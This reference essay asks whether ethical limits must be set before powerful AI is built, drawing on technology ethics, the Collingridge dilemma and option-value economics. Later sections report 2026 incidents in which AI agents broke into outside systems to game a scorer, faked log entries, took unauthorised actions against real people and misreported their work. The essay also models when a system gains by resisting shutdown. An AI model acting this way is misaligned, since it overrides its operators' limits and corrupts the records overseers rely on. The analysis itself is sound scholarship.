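# Must ethical limits be settled before powerful AI is built, and can technology ethics justify them?

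## What does "ethics first" mean?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), "ethics first" is the view that people should answer certain moral questions about a technology before they build or release it. Philosophers, ethics institutes, officials and some engineers use this phrase or similar ones, but they do not all mean the same thing. Some only want designers to think about ethics early, while others want certain work to stop until a condition is met.

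Historically, ethical limits have mostly come after the technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* cites nuclear power, cars and plastics as technologies that prompted serious efforts at control, usually only after some damage. The same entry defines AI broadly, as any artificial computational system with complex behaviour that helps it reach goals. That includes spam filters, which nobody proposes to halt until ethical questions are settled. The argument concerns powerful AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work and can act on its own over long periods. People who want limits beforehand worry most about loss of control, a state in which nobody can any longer stop, correct or replace a system whose actions people reject. A society in that state could not add limits to its AI the way carmakers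 later added seat belts.

### The claim and its versions

The precedence claim is that people must settle certain ethical questions before anyone develops or deploys powerful AI. Anyone who accepts this claim also accepts at least one precedence constraint, which is a limit on research or deployment that holds until someone meets a stated condition, called the release condition. The limit holds no matter what benefits people give up in the meantime. Otherwise, it would be one more consideration to weigh against profit, health and convenience, and a large enough benefit could always override it.

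Both "before" and "settled" are vague. A limit that applies before research would stop people from studying how to make such systems. It would also stop plenty of harmless work, since nobody can tell in advance which results in computer science will matter. A limit on training would allow the research but block the large computing run in which a model acquires its abilities from data. A limit on deployment would prevent only the release or use of a finished model. Checking at deployment makes sense for most products, but a developer can run a finished model inside the company for months before any customer uses it, so a check at that point would do little to reassure someone who fears loss of control.

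"Settled" is even vaguer. It might mean agreement on a moral theory, a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. It might mean a list of outcomes that everyone concerned rules out, even if their reasons differ. For example, two people can both refuse to let humanity lose control of its future while disagreeing about every deeper moral question. Or it might mean only a procedure that specifies who decides, on what evidence, and with what right of appeal.

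These choices produce versions of "ethics first" that differ greatly in how much they require. Philosophers have argued about moral theory for more than two thousand years, so a ban on AI research until they agree would in practice never end. Requiring a decision procedure before deployment is much more modest, and most countries already do this for medicines and aircraft. A person can consistently think the research ban is absurd and the deployment procedure is overdue.

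### Four questions for any prior limit

It helps to put the same questions to every version. The four-part test used here is this reference's own device and has no standing in the literature. For any proposed precedence constraint, the questions are:

1. What does the limit bar?
2. Why does that outrank the benefits of going ahead?
3. Whom does it bind?
4. What would lift it?

In most countries, for example, a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. The ban applies to sale, so laboratory research and supervised trials in volunteers can continue. It takes priority over the benefits of earlier sale because patients and their doctors cannot judge an untested drug for themselves, and a harmful one may injure many people before anyone notices the pattern. The ban applies to every company that wants to sell in that country. The regulator lifts it when there is evidence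 from trials that the drug works and is safe enough for its stated use.

Under this rule, some patients who would have benefited suffer or die while the trials run, and many regulators make exceptions for people who have no other treatment. Still, all four questions have definite answers, and reaching them took fairly little ethics. It required a standard of evidence and a body to apply it, but no agreement on moral theory. The drug case is easier than AI in that a trial limits the harm from a bad drug to a limited number of volunteers, and the company can meet the release condition by testing. The two sides disagree partly about whether anyone could test powerful AI within similar bounds.

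### Who holds which version

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, used the phrase "ethics-first approach" in the title of his introduction to *Ethics, Governance, and Policies in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He calls for steering innovation rather than limiting it. Laws and norms, he writes, concern the direction of innovation, not its speed, and if people like where they are heading, they cannot get there quickly enough. He wants society to treat AI as a "normal technology". He dismisses predictions of a superintelligence that dominates humanity and thinks the people who spread them should apologise. The risks he takes seriously are the manipulation of everyday choices, pressure on privacy, cyberconflict and the use of AI by organised crime.

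His later work puts more weight on timing. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2024) points out that agriculture took millennia to transform societies fully and industry took centuries, while the digital revolution is doing so within one generation. He argues that societies must therefore anticipate the effects on work and education now, because the cost of repairing them afterwards will be "astronomical". This is a good reason to start planning early, but not to delay building AI, and the remedies he lists (retraining, educational reform, social safety nets) do not require any developer to hold anything back. On the four-part test, Floridi's ethics-first approach bars nothing in particular, so the question of what would lift the bar does not apply.

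Floridi's method is typical of mainstream technology ethics, which here means the most widely used approaches to assessing and guiding technology, chiefly design methods, responsible innovation and lists of principles. Design methods aim to build values into the product. Responsible innovation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a slogan for much European research, requires innovators to anticipate effects, involve the public and respond to what they learn. Floridi's own list of principles, in a 2023 book, consists of doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how a system works and who is responsible for it). He writes that, now that we have these principles, "we need to shift from chasing to leading".

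The Ethics Centre, an Australian institute, offers a stricter ranking. In *Ethical by Design*, Beard and Longstaff start from the maxim that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and add their own governing principle, "ought before can". Designers should work out why they would want to build something before they look into whether they can. The resulting ranking sounds absolute: "Adherence to ethical principles should trump all other opportunities and concerns." The rule applies to every designer, and technologists must show how their product satisfies each principle in a form that a reasonable outsider can understand and a third party can check.

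So far this looks like a precedence constraint, but one of the principles is net benefit, to maximise good and minimise bad. The benefits that ethics was supposed to outrank therefore count as part of ethics, and the designer of a hazardous but very useful machine cannot tell from the rule whether to stop. Beard and Longstaff were writing about everything from wheelbarrows to weapons, though, and mainly for cases where the moral problem is hard to see. They think people already reflect best on prominent subjects such as nuclear power.

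Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, comes closer to making ethics a real precondition for technology. In *Ethics Is More Important than Technology* (2020), he recounts a conversation with several AI researchers about whether to freely release a hypothetical program that could read as well as a clever high school student. The researchers thought of the effort it would save on email, while Green thought a state could use it to read everyone's messages. They answered that this would be illegal. When he said it would happen in other countries anyway, they replied that this was beyond their control.

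Green concludes that ethics is "always the measure of technology". He argues that technologists should judge their own work first, and that regulators must do it if they refuse. For most tools, he accepts the Latin saying that abuse does not take away use, so people may cut vegetables with a knife even though knives can kill. He makes an exception for technologies that threaten human existence, since "no finite benefit can justify risking an infinite loss". He wants humanity to give up powers it cannot control and to coordinate globally to keep them in check.

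The argument about infinite loss relies on expected value. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite gain can balance it. But holding AI back may also carry some tiny chance of extinction, say from a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. Both courses would then have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation would favour neither. In his next sentence, Green makes the milder claim that people should not risk extinction for the sake of any *small* benefit. Hardly anyone would disagree, but this leaves open what to do about large benefits, which are what AI developers promise.

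In China, where "ethics first" is also an official principle of science policy, two texts from the summer of 2026 approach the question differently. In *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*, Wang and Zhang (2026), philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, argue that not everything AI could do is something people ought to have it do. Their main example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Daoist text *Zhuangzi* whose effortless knife work is good for his health. If engineers built a smart knife that could see every joint and cut better than he does, it would be expensive, farmers would have to ship their cattle to a central plant, and the butcher would lose work that did him good. In Wang and Zhang's view, the fact that the knife could be made does not settle whether anyone should make it.

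Wang and Zhang want each possible direction of AI development assessed in advance, to decide which may continue and which should be halted. Continuing governance and periodic review would follow. They argue this partly because some harms may be irreversible. Existing guidelines, they say, mostly respond to harms that have already appeared, whereas AI may wear down human senses, attention and face-to-face contact so gradually that by the time the damage is obvious, it is often too late to reverse. They describe the goal as a rational balance between the possible and the ought, but the pursuit of benefit may not cross the bottom line of virtue, and they would prohibit inventions that injure human nature or dignity. It is less clear where that line lies. The nearest thing to a criterion is how well human abilities and AI applications adapt to each other, which a regulator would struggle to apply.

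Loss of control plays no part in this. The two philosophers attribute the fear that AI might one day rule people to deification of the technology. They say AI imitates only the analytic work of the brain's left hemisphere and cannot in principle replace intuition. Even if that were true, it would not be much comfort, because a machine could be hard to stop without thinking as people do.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, start from superintelligence, the case that Floridi dismisses. Their paper, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), distinguishes general AI, which approaches human level and can apply what it learns in one field to another, from superintelligence, which markedly exceeds people in the most important kinds of thought and action. Here, "powerful AI" covers superintelligence and the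 more capable end of general AI. The group thinks the laws, institutions and engineering standards that now make up AI ethics will be inadequate for superintelligence, because it changes how people live and relate to one another as well as what can go wrong with a tool.

The Fudan text uses the phrase "ethics up front" (伦理前置) for a requirement at the design stage, and does not demand a halt. Developers should establish whether a system's purpose is legitimate, whether they need AI for it at all, and who is responsible. Yang and colleagues warn that governance by stages easily turns into paperwork. They instead propose a revisable contract between humans and machines. Software would monitor an AI system for moral conflicts, such as an order to save a life that would require breaking an order to protect privacy. When it found one, it would suspend the decision and pass it to a committee of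 philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public, whose ruling would become a new rule in the system. The group sets out a three-year rollout, with a target of catching at least 90% of conflicts.

This scheme requires human judgement before each individual act, but not before the technology is developed. Its rule on who may change the contract fits awkwardly with that. Yang and colleagues would give a superintelligence a vote equal to a person's, reasoning that humans would be far weaker than the machine, so it would have no reason to obey a contract that had become a mere command. If so, people would do better to fix the terms before such a system exists, while they are still the stronger party, and the contract would become a precedence constraint after all. Yang and colleagues instead trust the parties' ability to keep revising it.

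### The case for ethics alongside the technology

Opponents of the precedence claim think moral judgement should develop together with the technology, because people judge badly what they have not yet seen in use. Beard and Longstaff themselves concede that nobody can fully determine an artefact's purpose before people use it. Early warnings about new technology have also often been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists fears that trains were too fast for souls and that telephones would destroy personal communication, along with the correct fear that cars would kill children. It was hard to tell at the outset which warnings were right, so a limit set that early may well guard against the wrong thing.

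Waiting can also do harm. In the Syndicate symposium, the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo takes up Floridi's warning that fear, ignorance or overreaction may lead a society to underuse AI. He suggests that underuse of technology in health care may cost Italy 1 to 2% of its national income. The estimate is his own and rests on a good many assumptions, but the harm would matter even if the figure were much smaller. People who go without a treatment because its developers had to wait are as badly off as people harmed by a faulty treatment, and they are much harder to notice. Floridi replies that the governance of AI has to be dynamic and adaptable, with principles and particular judgements each revised in light of the other as the technology changes. So although his title includes "ethics-first", his position is in practice fairly close to the view that ethics should keep pace with technology.

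All this depends on mistakes remaining correctable. According to the Collingridge dilemma, a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown and hard to change once they are known. This already casts doubt on whether mistakes with ordinary technologies can be corrected. The doubt is greater for powerful AI, because a single error that led to loss of control would also prevent people from learning from it.

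## Why not set limits later?

When people write rules after seeing what a technology does, they can respond to actual accidents and don't have to give up benefits to prevent harms that would never have happened. Anyone who wants limits on AI beforehand therefore has to explain why this usual practice would fail for AI, and most explanations are about timing.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge set out the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) traces his argument to two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects. People have to know that the effects exist or are coming, and they have to be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought the two rarely hold at the same time. While few people use a technology, its effects have not yet appeared, which is the information problem.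 By the time they do, so much else depends on the technology that "control has become costly and slow", which is the power problem.

His example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee what cars would do to the air, or the trouble that lead in petrol would cause. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not work out until around 1950 that car exhaust was producing the smog over Los Angeles. By then, cities, jobs and whole industries depended on the car.

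People who favour early limits tend to stress the power problem, but Collingridge also argued that at the early stage people know too little to justify controlling the technology at all. A cautious regulator in 1908 might have restricted the wrong feature of the car and left the exhaust unregulated. The Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation* makes a related objection to requiring full assessment before any commercial use. A complete assessment of a complex project is often not feasible, so a strict rule would stop many important projects from starting. The dilemma therefore favours early limits over late ones only with the further premise that acting too late would be much worse than acting too early or in the wrong place. For powerful AI, that premise is that loss of control would leave no second chance.

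The dilemma is also milder in practice than it sounds. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, an environmental lawyer at the University of California, Los Angeles, compares it with several decades of experience. A new technology often does harm in a familiar way. A new engine may be hard to understand, but chemists know what its exhaust gases do in the air. In such cases, supporters of regulation often lose the first dispute or two and then win as the harm grows and cleaner methods get cheaper. Civil aviation and nuclear power were harder to analyse, but competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or highly standardised machines and could build in several layers of protection.

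Parson finds the dilemma more severe when a technology does harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people respond to it, or when the technology has no clear boundary, and he gives AI as an example of the last. A rule about "AI" may cover harmless programs and miss dangerous ones, so it is especially hard to say what a limit on AI would bar. Parson sees good news in the history of cars and pollution, but he counts regulation that arrives late and then catches up as a success only if nature undergoes no sudden collapses or irreversible changes. That history is therefore somewhat reassuring about harms that a society can repair, but it is not much of a guide to loss of control.

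### Keeping decisions correctable

Anticipatory ethics, the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to shape it, tries to reduce the information problem. Collingridge did not expect this to achieve much. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that error is unavoidable, and he wanted people's choices of technology to be "corrigible". If a corrigible decision is mistaken, people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, and any damage they cannot soon undo at little expense is small.

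In practice this means keeping alternatives open, limiting unrecoverable spending, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the warning signs Collingridge looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in poor countries and the American space shuttle. His general advice was to avoid any decision that cannot be taken in small steps.

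Much AI passes this test. A company that releases a faulty writing assistant can withdraw it and apologise. The largest models do worse, because training them takes expensive data centres built for the purpose. A system that people could not stop would fail the test completely. Collingridge offered his remedy as an alternative to forecasting, but when applied to powerful AI, it comes close to a precedence constraint. It would bar anyone from building a system that people might be unable to withdraw. Meeting the release condition would be good evidence that people could withdraw a system.

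Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how often things will go wrong and how badly. In 1908 nobody could have put a price on monitoring the air for pollution. When a problem is urgent, as in Croy's example of the search for an AIDS cure, a less flexible course may be more reasonable. He adds that people in complete ignorance have no reason to prefer the correctable path and might as well choose at random. He would settle for having some correctable options among those under development.

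Croy is right that the remedy needs some prediction, but the prediction can be crude. People can know that an uncontrolled AI's builders could not correct it without knowing what it would do, though they need some reason to think that control could fail. Croy himself accepts that slow development is justified where people can reliably predict a danger.

### Momentum and the pace of AI

The historian Thomas Hughes described the power problem as a gradual process, which he called technological momentum. While a system is young, people can decide fairly freely what it is for. As it grows, other arrangements form around it, and it begins to shape the society that made it. For example, many cities in the American West grew up around the car, and living without one is much harder there than in East Coast cities, which took shape before the car.

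Collingridge called one way this happens the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to rise, so they build more power stations to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, and the forecast appears correct. Something similar could happen if companies built data centres for an expected demand and then looked for work to fill them. Genus and Stirling explain that competition adds to the effect, because rival firms and states try to win on one path and stop considering others. Even an entirely obedient AI could become very hard to withdraw once hospitals and banks had dismissed the people who used to do its work.

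Momentum does not make a technology permanent, however. Cars became cleaner, and many Americans turned against nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although the industry was by then established. Momentum makes late limits harder to impose, so it is a reason to consider limits early. Anyone who claims that late limits would be impossible has to argue that people would lose control of AI.

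In a 2009 book, the writer Larry Downes stated the pacing problem as a law that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The Ethics Centre applies the idea to ethics and says that AI develops significantly faster than people can deliberate about the moral questions it raises. The Centre does not measure either speed, and it is not obvious how to measure the speed of deliberation. Still, a legislature or a public inquiry plausibly needs longer than a company needs to release a new model.

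If so, people should start deliberating early. It is less clear that anyone should stop building, because a pause helps only if people use the time. The open letter of March 2023 called for laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols. Six months might have been enough to draft some.

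### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of such pauses in the 1970s, while studying land use. A developer who leaves an old forest alone this year can still build on it next year, but he cannot restore it after building. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently studied such choices. Henry's case was a ring motorway around Paris that would cut through public forests. The usual method was to replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and then compare the totals. Both papers showed that this method leads to irreversible decisions too often when better information is on the way, even if the decision-maker does not particularly dislike risk.

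The method leaves out what economists call option value (or quasi-option value), the value of being able to decide after learning more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a two-period version. Let B(1, θ) be the later benefit if the land has been developed and B(0, θ) the later benefit if it has not, where θ stands for the facts that nobody yet knows. E means the average over the possible facts, weighted by their probabilities. Then:

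Option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

The expression before the minus sign is the result of learning the facts and then choosing the better course. The expression after it is the result of choosing the course that looks better on average, without learning them. The difference cannot be negative, since someone with the facts can always make the same choice as someone without them. It is zero when nothing one might learn would change the choice.

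Suppose an irreversible project gains 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 500 with probability 0.1. On average it is worth 90 − 50 = 40, so a decision-maker who looks only at the average goes ahead. Now suppose the decision-maker can wait, but waiting reduces the gain by 10.

| Choice | Good case (0.9) | Bad case (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Go ahead now | +100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait and learn the truth | +90 | 0 | 81 |
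| Wait and learn nothing | +90 | −500 | 31 |

A delay that reveals the truth is worth 81, because the decision-maker can cancel the project in the bad case. A delay that reveals nothing is worth 31, which is less than going ahead at once. The option value is 81 − 31 = 50, and all of it comes from avoiding a one-in-ten chance of losing 500. The project is equally irreversible in both cases, so irreversibility favours waiting only if people learn something in the meantime. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the chance to learn as a separate requirement for quasi-option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

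The information gained by waiting need not be perfect. Suppose that during the delay people run a test that never gives a false alarm but often misses the danger. Waiting would still beat going ahead if the test caught more than 18% of bad cases, a low standard that helps the case for delay. But waiting is reasonable only if somebody is learning more in the meantime. Each delay in which nobody learns anything lowers the project's value by another 9 on average, and after five of them the project is no longer worth doing.

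The same arithmetic shows why people sensibly regulate most things late. If the loss in the bad case were below 90, going ahead would beat even a delay that revealed everything. The loss might be that small because the harm is mild or because people can easily undo it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that some irreversible projects are worth starting immediately, and that Arrow and Fisher never denied it. Waiting also involves losses, which Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes as a premium for staying flexible, and that premium can be too high. If the delay used up more than about 55 of the gain of 100, even perfect information would not be worth waiting for. For a medical AI, the losses from waiting would include deaths, which are also irreversible.

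Two of the assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that whoever waits keeps control of the decision. If a rival company builds the same system anyway, the cautious company suffers both the delay and the same loss as everyone else. The Ethics Centre doubts that a pause would hold without the threat of military force, since few businesses or nations will willingly fall behind. A limit based on option value therefore has to bind enough of those who could build the system to keep the choice open. The second assumption is that someone can supply the figure of 0.1. There is no agreed figure for powerful AI, and people invoke the precautionary principle in situations like this.

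### Can people learn without building?

If people can learn about the dangers of powerful AI only by building it, waiting would reveal nothing and, on the figures above, would be a mistake. Fisher and Hanemann call learning from the development itself "dependent", and learning from another source, such as a research programme, "independent". They agree that dependent learning strengthens the case for doing some development.

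Economists who study AI have a similar disagreement. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time while different sectors decide whether to adopt it. The best course in their model is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical growth is a reason for slower adoption. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains the intuition that it is easier to change course before many industries depend on the new tools.

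Gans (2025) shows in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that this kind of conclusion depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn only from real use, faster adoption is generally better because society gets the benefits and discovers the harms sooner. The argument is stronger when adoption is reversible. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess outside a real market.

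Gans is probably right about harms like these. No laboratory study could show what ten years of AI tutoring would do to schools, and a society can survive a bad decade in its schools and learn from it. But if going ahead is the only way to discover the bad case, the decision-maker in the worked example loses the full 500 before discovering it. So one can accept Gans's argument for AI tutors but reject it for systems that might escape human control.

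There are also usually options between building everything and building nothing. Fisher and Hanemann ask how much development it takes to get the information. An oil company that does not know whether there is enough oil off the California coast to be worth extracting can drill a few exploratory wells before it commits to a whole field. For environmental damage, Fisher and Hanemann think separate research usually provides the answer, with little or no development. The AI equivalent of exploratory wells is staged development, in which a developer trains a smaller model, tests it on isolated computers, releases it to a few users and has to pass a check before each further step. Gans himself favours a similar approach in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, where he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

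In the worked example, suppose a trial reveals the truth, delays the project as before and loses only 50 in the bad case. The trial is worth 81 − 5 = 76, nearly as much as the 81 from learning the truth without any loss. If the trial can cause the full loss of 500, its value drops to 31, the same as waiting and learning nothing, so staging works only when people can contain the trial.

The trial's results also have to apply to the next stage. An exploratory well can find oil because the oil is already there, but a weaker AI may lack the abilities that would make a stronger one hard to stop. If so, its passing every test would be little evidence that its successor is safe. Developers can reduce this problem by taking smaller steps, but they cannot remove it unless warning signs appear before the danger does. Any limits on the steps will also be based on incomplete knowledge. Parson accepts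 that regulators may have to control risky technologies early and somewhat too strictly, but he wants them to be able to loosen or tighten the rules as they learn. He would give technical bodies more power to do this, and admits that it would reduce democratic control somewhat.

Another approach is to change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For AI, this would put work on monitoring and stopping systems ahead of work on making them more capable. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, writers on AI risk, later suggested a broader version in which society's wisdom and understanding of risk advance faster than its technological power. This is close to "ethics first", and it gives people specific work to do during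 a delay.

Somebody has to judge in advance which research is protective, which raises the information problem again. A method for making AI follow instructions more reliably would also make it more useful and could speed up its adoption. Some safety research may need fairly advanced models, but other work can start without them. For example, a government can decide who has the authority to order a shutdown, and on what evidence, before anyone has built a system that might need one.

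## Could advanced AI escape human control?

The main reason to treat powerful AI differently from cars or educational software is the fear that people could lose control of it for good. The argument behind that fear has three premises:

1. People may give a system a purpose that differs from what they really want.
2. Most purposes give a system reasons to keep running and to gain resources.
3. A capable enough system could act on those reasons against its operators.

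If all three are true, the operators could be unable to correct a mistake in the stated purpose. The conclusion is only that this could happen, and people who accept the argument still disagree widely about how likely it is.

### How the argument works

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in machines and animals, raised the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was concerned about machines that act too fast for people to step in. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". The danger he described requires both a badly stated purpose and a machine that nobody can interrupt, since interrupting the machine would limit the damage.

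Engineers often see mild versions of this. In a well-known experiment from about a decade ago, an AI agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course, because the targets earned points. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier prefers the term "genie behavior", presumably after the spirit that grants a wish exactly as worded. A "purpose" in this sense need not involve a mind. A chess program has one, in that it reliably picks moves that make winning more likely.

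The computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied the second premise in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A program built to book travel or prove theorems cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off, and it would do better with more computing power. Staying on and gaining resources are useful steps towards almost any goal, even when the designers asked for nothing dangerous. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so people cannot count on a more intelligent machine to recognise that its goal is foolish and drop it.

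The premise depends on whether the system expects to lose more from being switched off than from preventing it. Suppose that finishing a task is worth V to the system, that the operators will switch it off first with probability q, and that the system loses c, on the same scale, by using a sure way to prevent this. A system that values only the task does better by preventing the switch-off whenever q × V is greater than c. If V is 100 and q is 0.1, it does better whenever c is less than 10. Designers can raise c by guarding the off switch, or by training the system to treat resistance as a failure. Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. However, longer and more valuable tasks raise V, and a more capable system may lower c by finding easier ways round the guard.

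The premise about capability is the hardest to establish. Escaping control for good is much harder than breaking a rule once, because a system would have to evade the people and software monitoring it, and then either keep running where its operators could not reach it or prevent them from shutting it down.

### What the worry adds to the precedence claim

Ordinary harms, such as those from lead in petrol, can be corrected late, though doing so is slow and costly. If people lost control of advanced AI, they could not correct the harm it caused, so the harm would continue indefinitely and they could no longer choose a different course.

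Supporters of a precedence constraint can use this argument to explain why a limit should outrank the benefits of going ahead, or at least why those benefits are not the only thing that counts. The argument gives no reason to hold back a translation program that its owner can switch off, however much the program harms translators. It applies only to systems that people might be unable to stop, so it is important to know how near such systems are.

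### What happened in 2026

Until July 2026, most of the evidence came from games and staged experiments. That month, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had set the agents to work on long tasks with little supervision.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could break into practice software and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. It had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had not given the agents internet access or a way to communicate with one another, but they got both, and went on to compromise parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

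OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and the records of about 1,300 agent runs. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

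The agents' motive fits Wiener's worry well, because they pursued a passing score when OpenAI wanted to know what they could do. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for other ways to pass. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks have this problem. The agents had worked out the hidden data early on, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the data was obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

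The evidence that AI systems seek resources and try to keep running is more mixed. OpenAI found that some agents stopped their own tasks to collect access and passwords that might be useful to the group, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect. But others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the rest. This does not refute Bostrom, who treats continuing to run only as a means to other goals, but it suggests that people should not expect every AI system to put its own survival first.

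Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and then joined it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries that agents produced while testing ways to fool the scorer. The false entries they found were small and obvious, but the researchers could have missed subtler ones. False entries matter for control because people rely on such records to learn what an AI has done.

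For the most part, nobody stopped the attack. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many runs ended for reasons the investigators do not know. By then the attack had turned up little about the scorer. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, after agents had gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in about a week after it happened. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related fault in early July did not understand what that meant.

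The investigation had limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They did not check OpenAI's account. They also had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught those agents making errors and could not rule out that some had lied, a problem that anyone who hopes to supervise AI with more AI will also face.

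A second incident came to light that month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

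Those nine runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but noted that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

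AISI avoids calling this an escape. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, had switched off the developers' filters, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty instruction made the task seem impossible to complete without going out of bounds. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instruction is only part of the explanation. Staff cannot yet tell how far the agents treated the situation as fictional.

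In the third case, which involved no break-in, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, having planned to release the model in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. OpenAI did not name the evaluations, so outsiders cannot judge how large the difference was.

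The cancelled model was better at sticking with hard tasks. OpenAI's explanation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, was that it had to choose between more persistence and more assurance that the model would stay within its authority. Customers want persistent assistants, but agents that would not give up also caused much of the trouble in July. If persistence comes with a tendency to exceed authority, ordinary commercial pressure will keep producing systems that look for ways around obstacles, including those people put there on purpose.

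### Unauthorised action and lost control

None of these cases was loss of control in the sense used here, because the operators still had the machines and the models. OpenAI quarantined the internal model after the July attack and has since deactivated it. The agents depended on their operators' computers and stopped when their runs ended. Some of the harm was irreversible, since agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset, but the operators could still stop the agents.

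The time it took people to notice and respond better measures how much control they had. The table also includes a September incident in which an agent that should have been offline reached a public chatbot during training.

| Incident in 2026 | Began | Operators' alert | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests: break-ins at outside companies | 9 July | 19 July | Began stopping runs the same day |
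| AISI tests: actions against outside people and organisations | 25 July | 28 July | Ended all runs within about an hour |
| OpenAI training: contact with a public chatbot | 20 September | After 15 minutes | Stopped the run about 2.5 hours later |

OpenAI's later figures are much better, but the September incident was far simpler, so the improvement may not carry over to a large attack. Even two and a half hours is a long time at the speed these agents work. In July, more than 50 agents found the main message board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of its first post.

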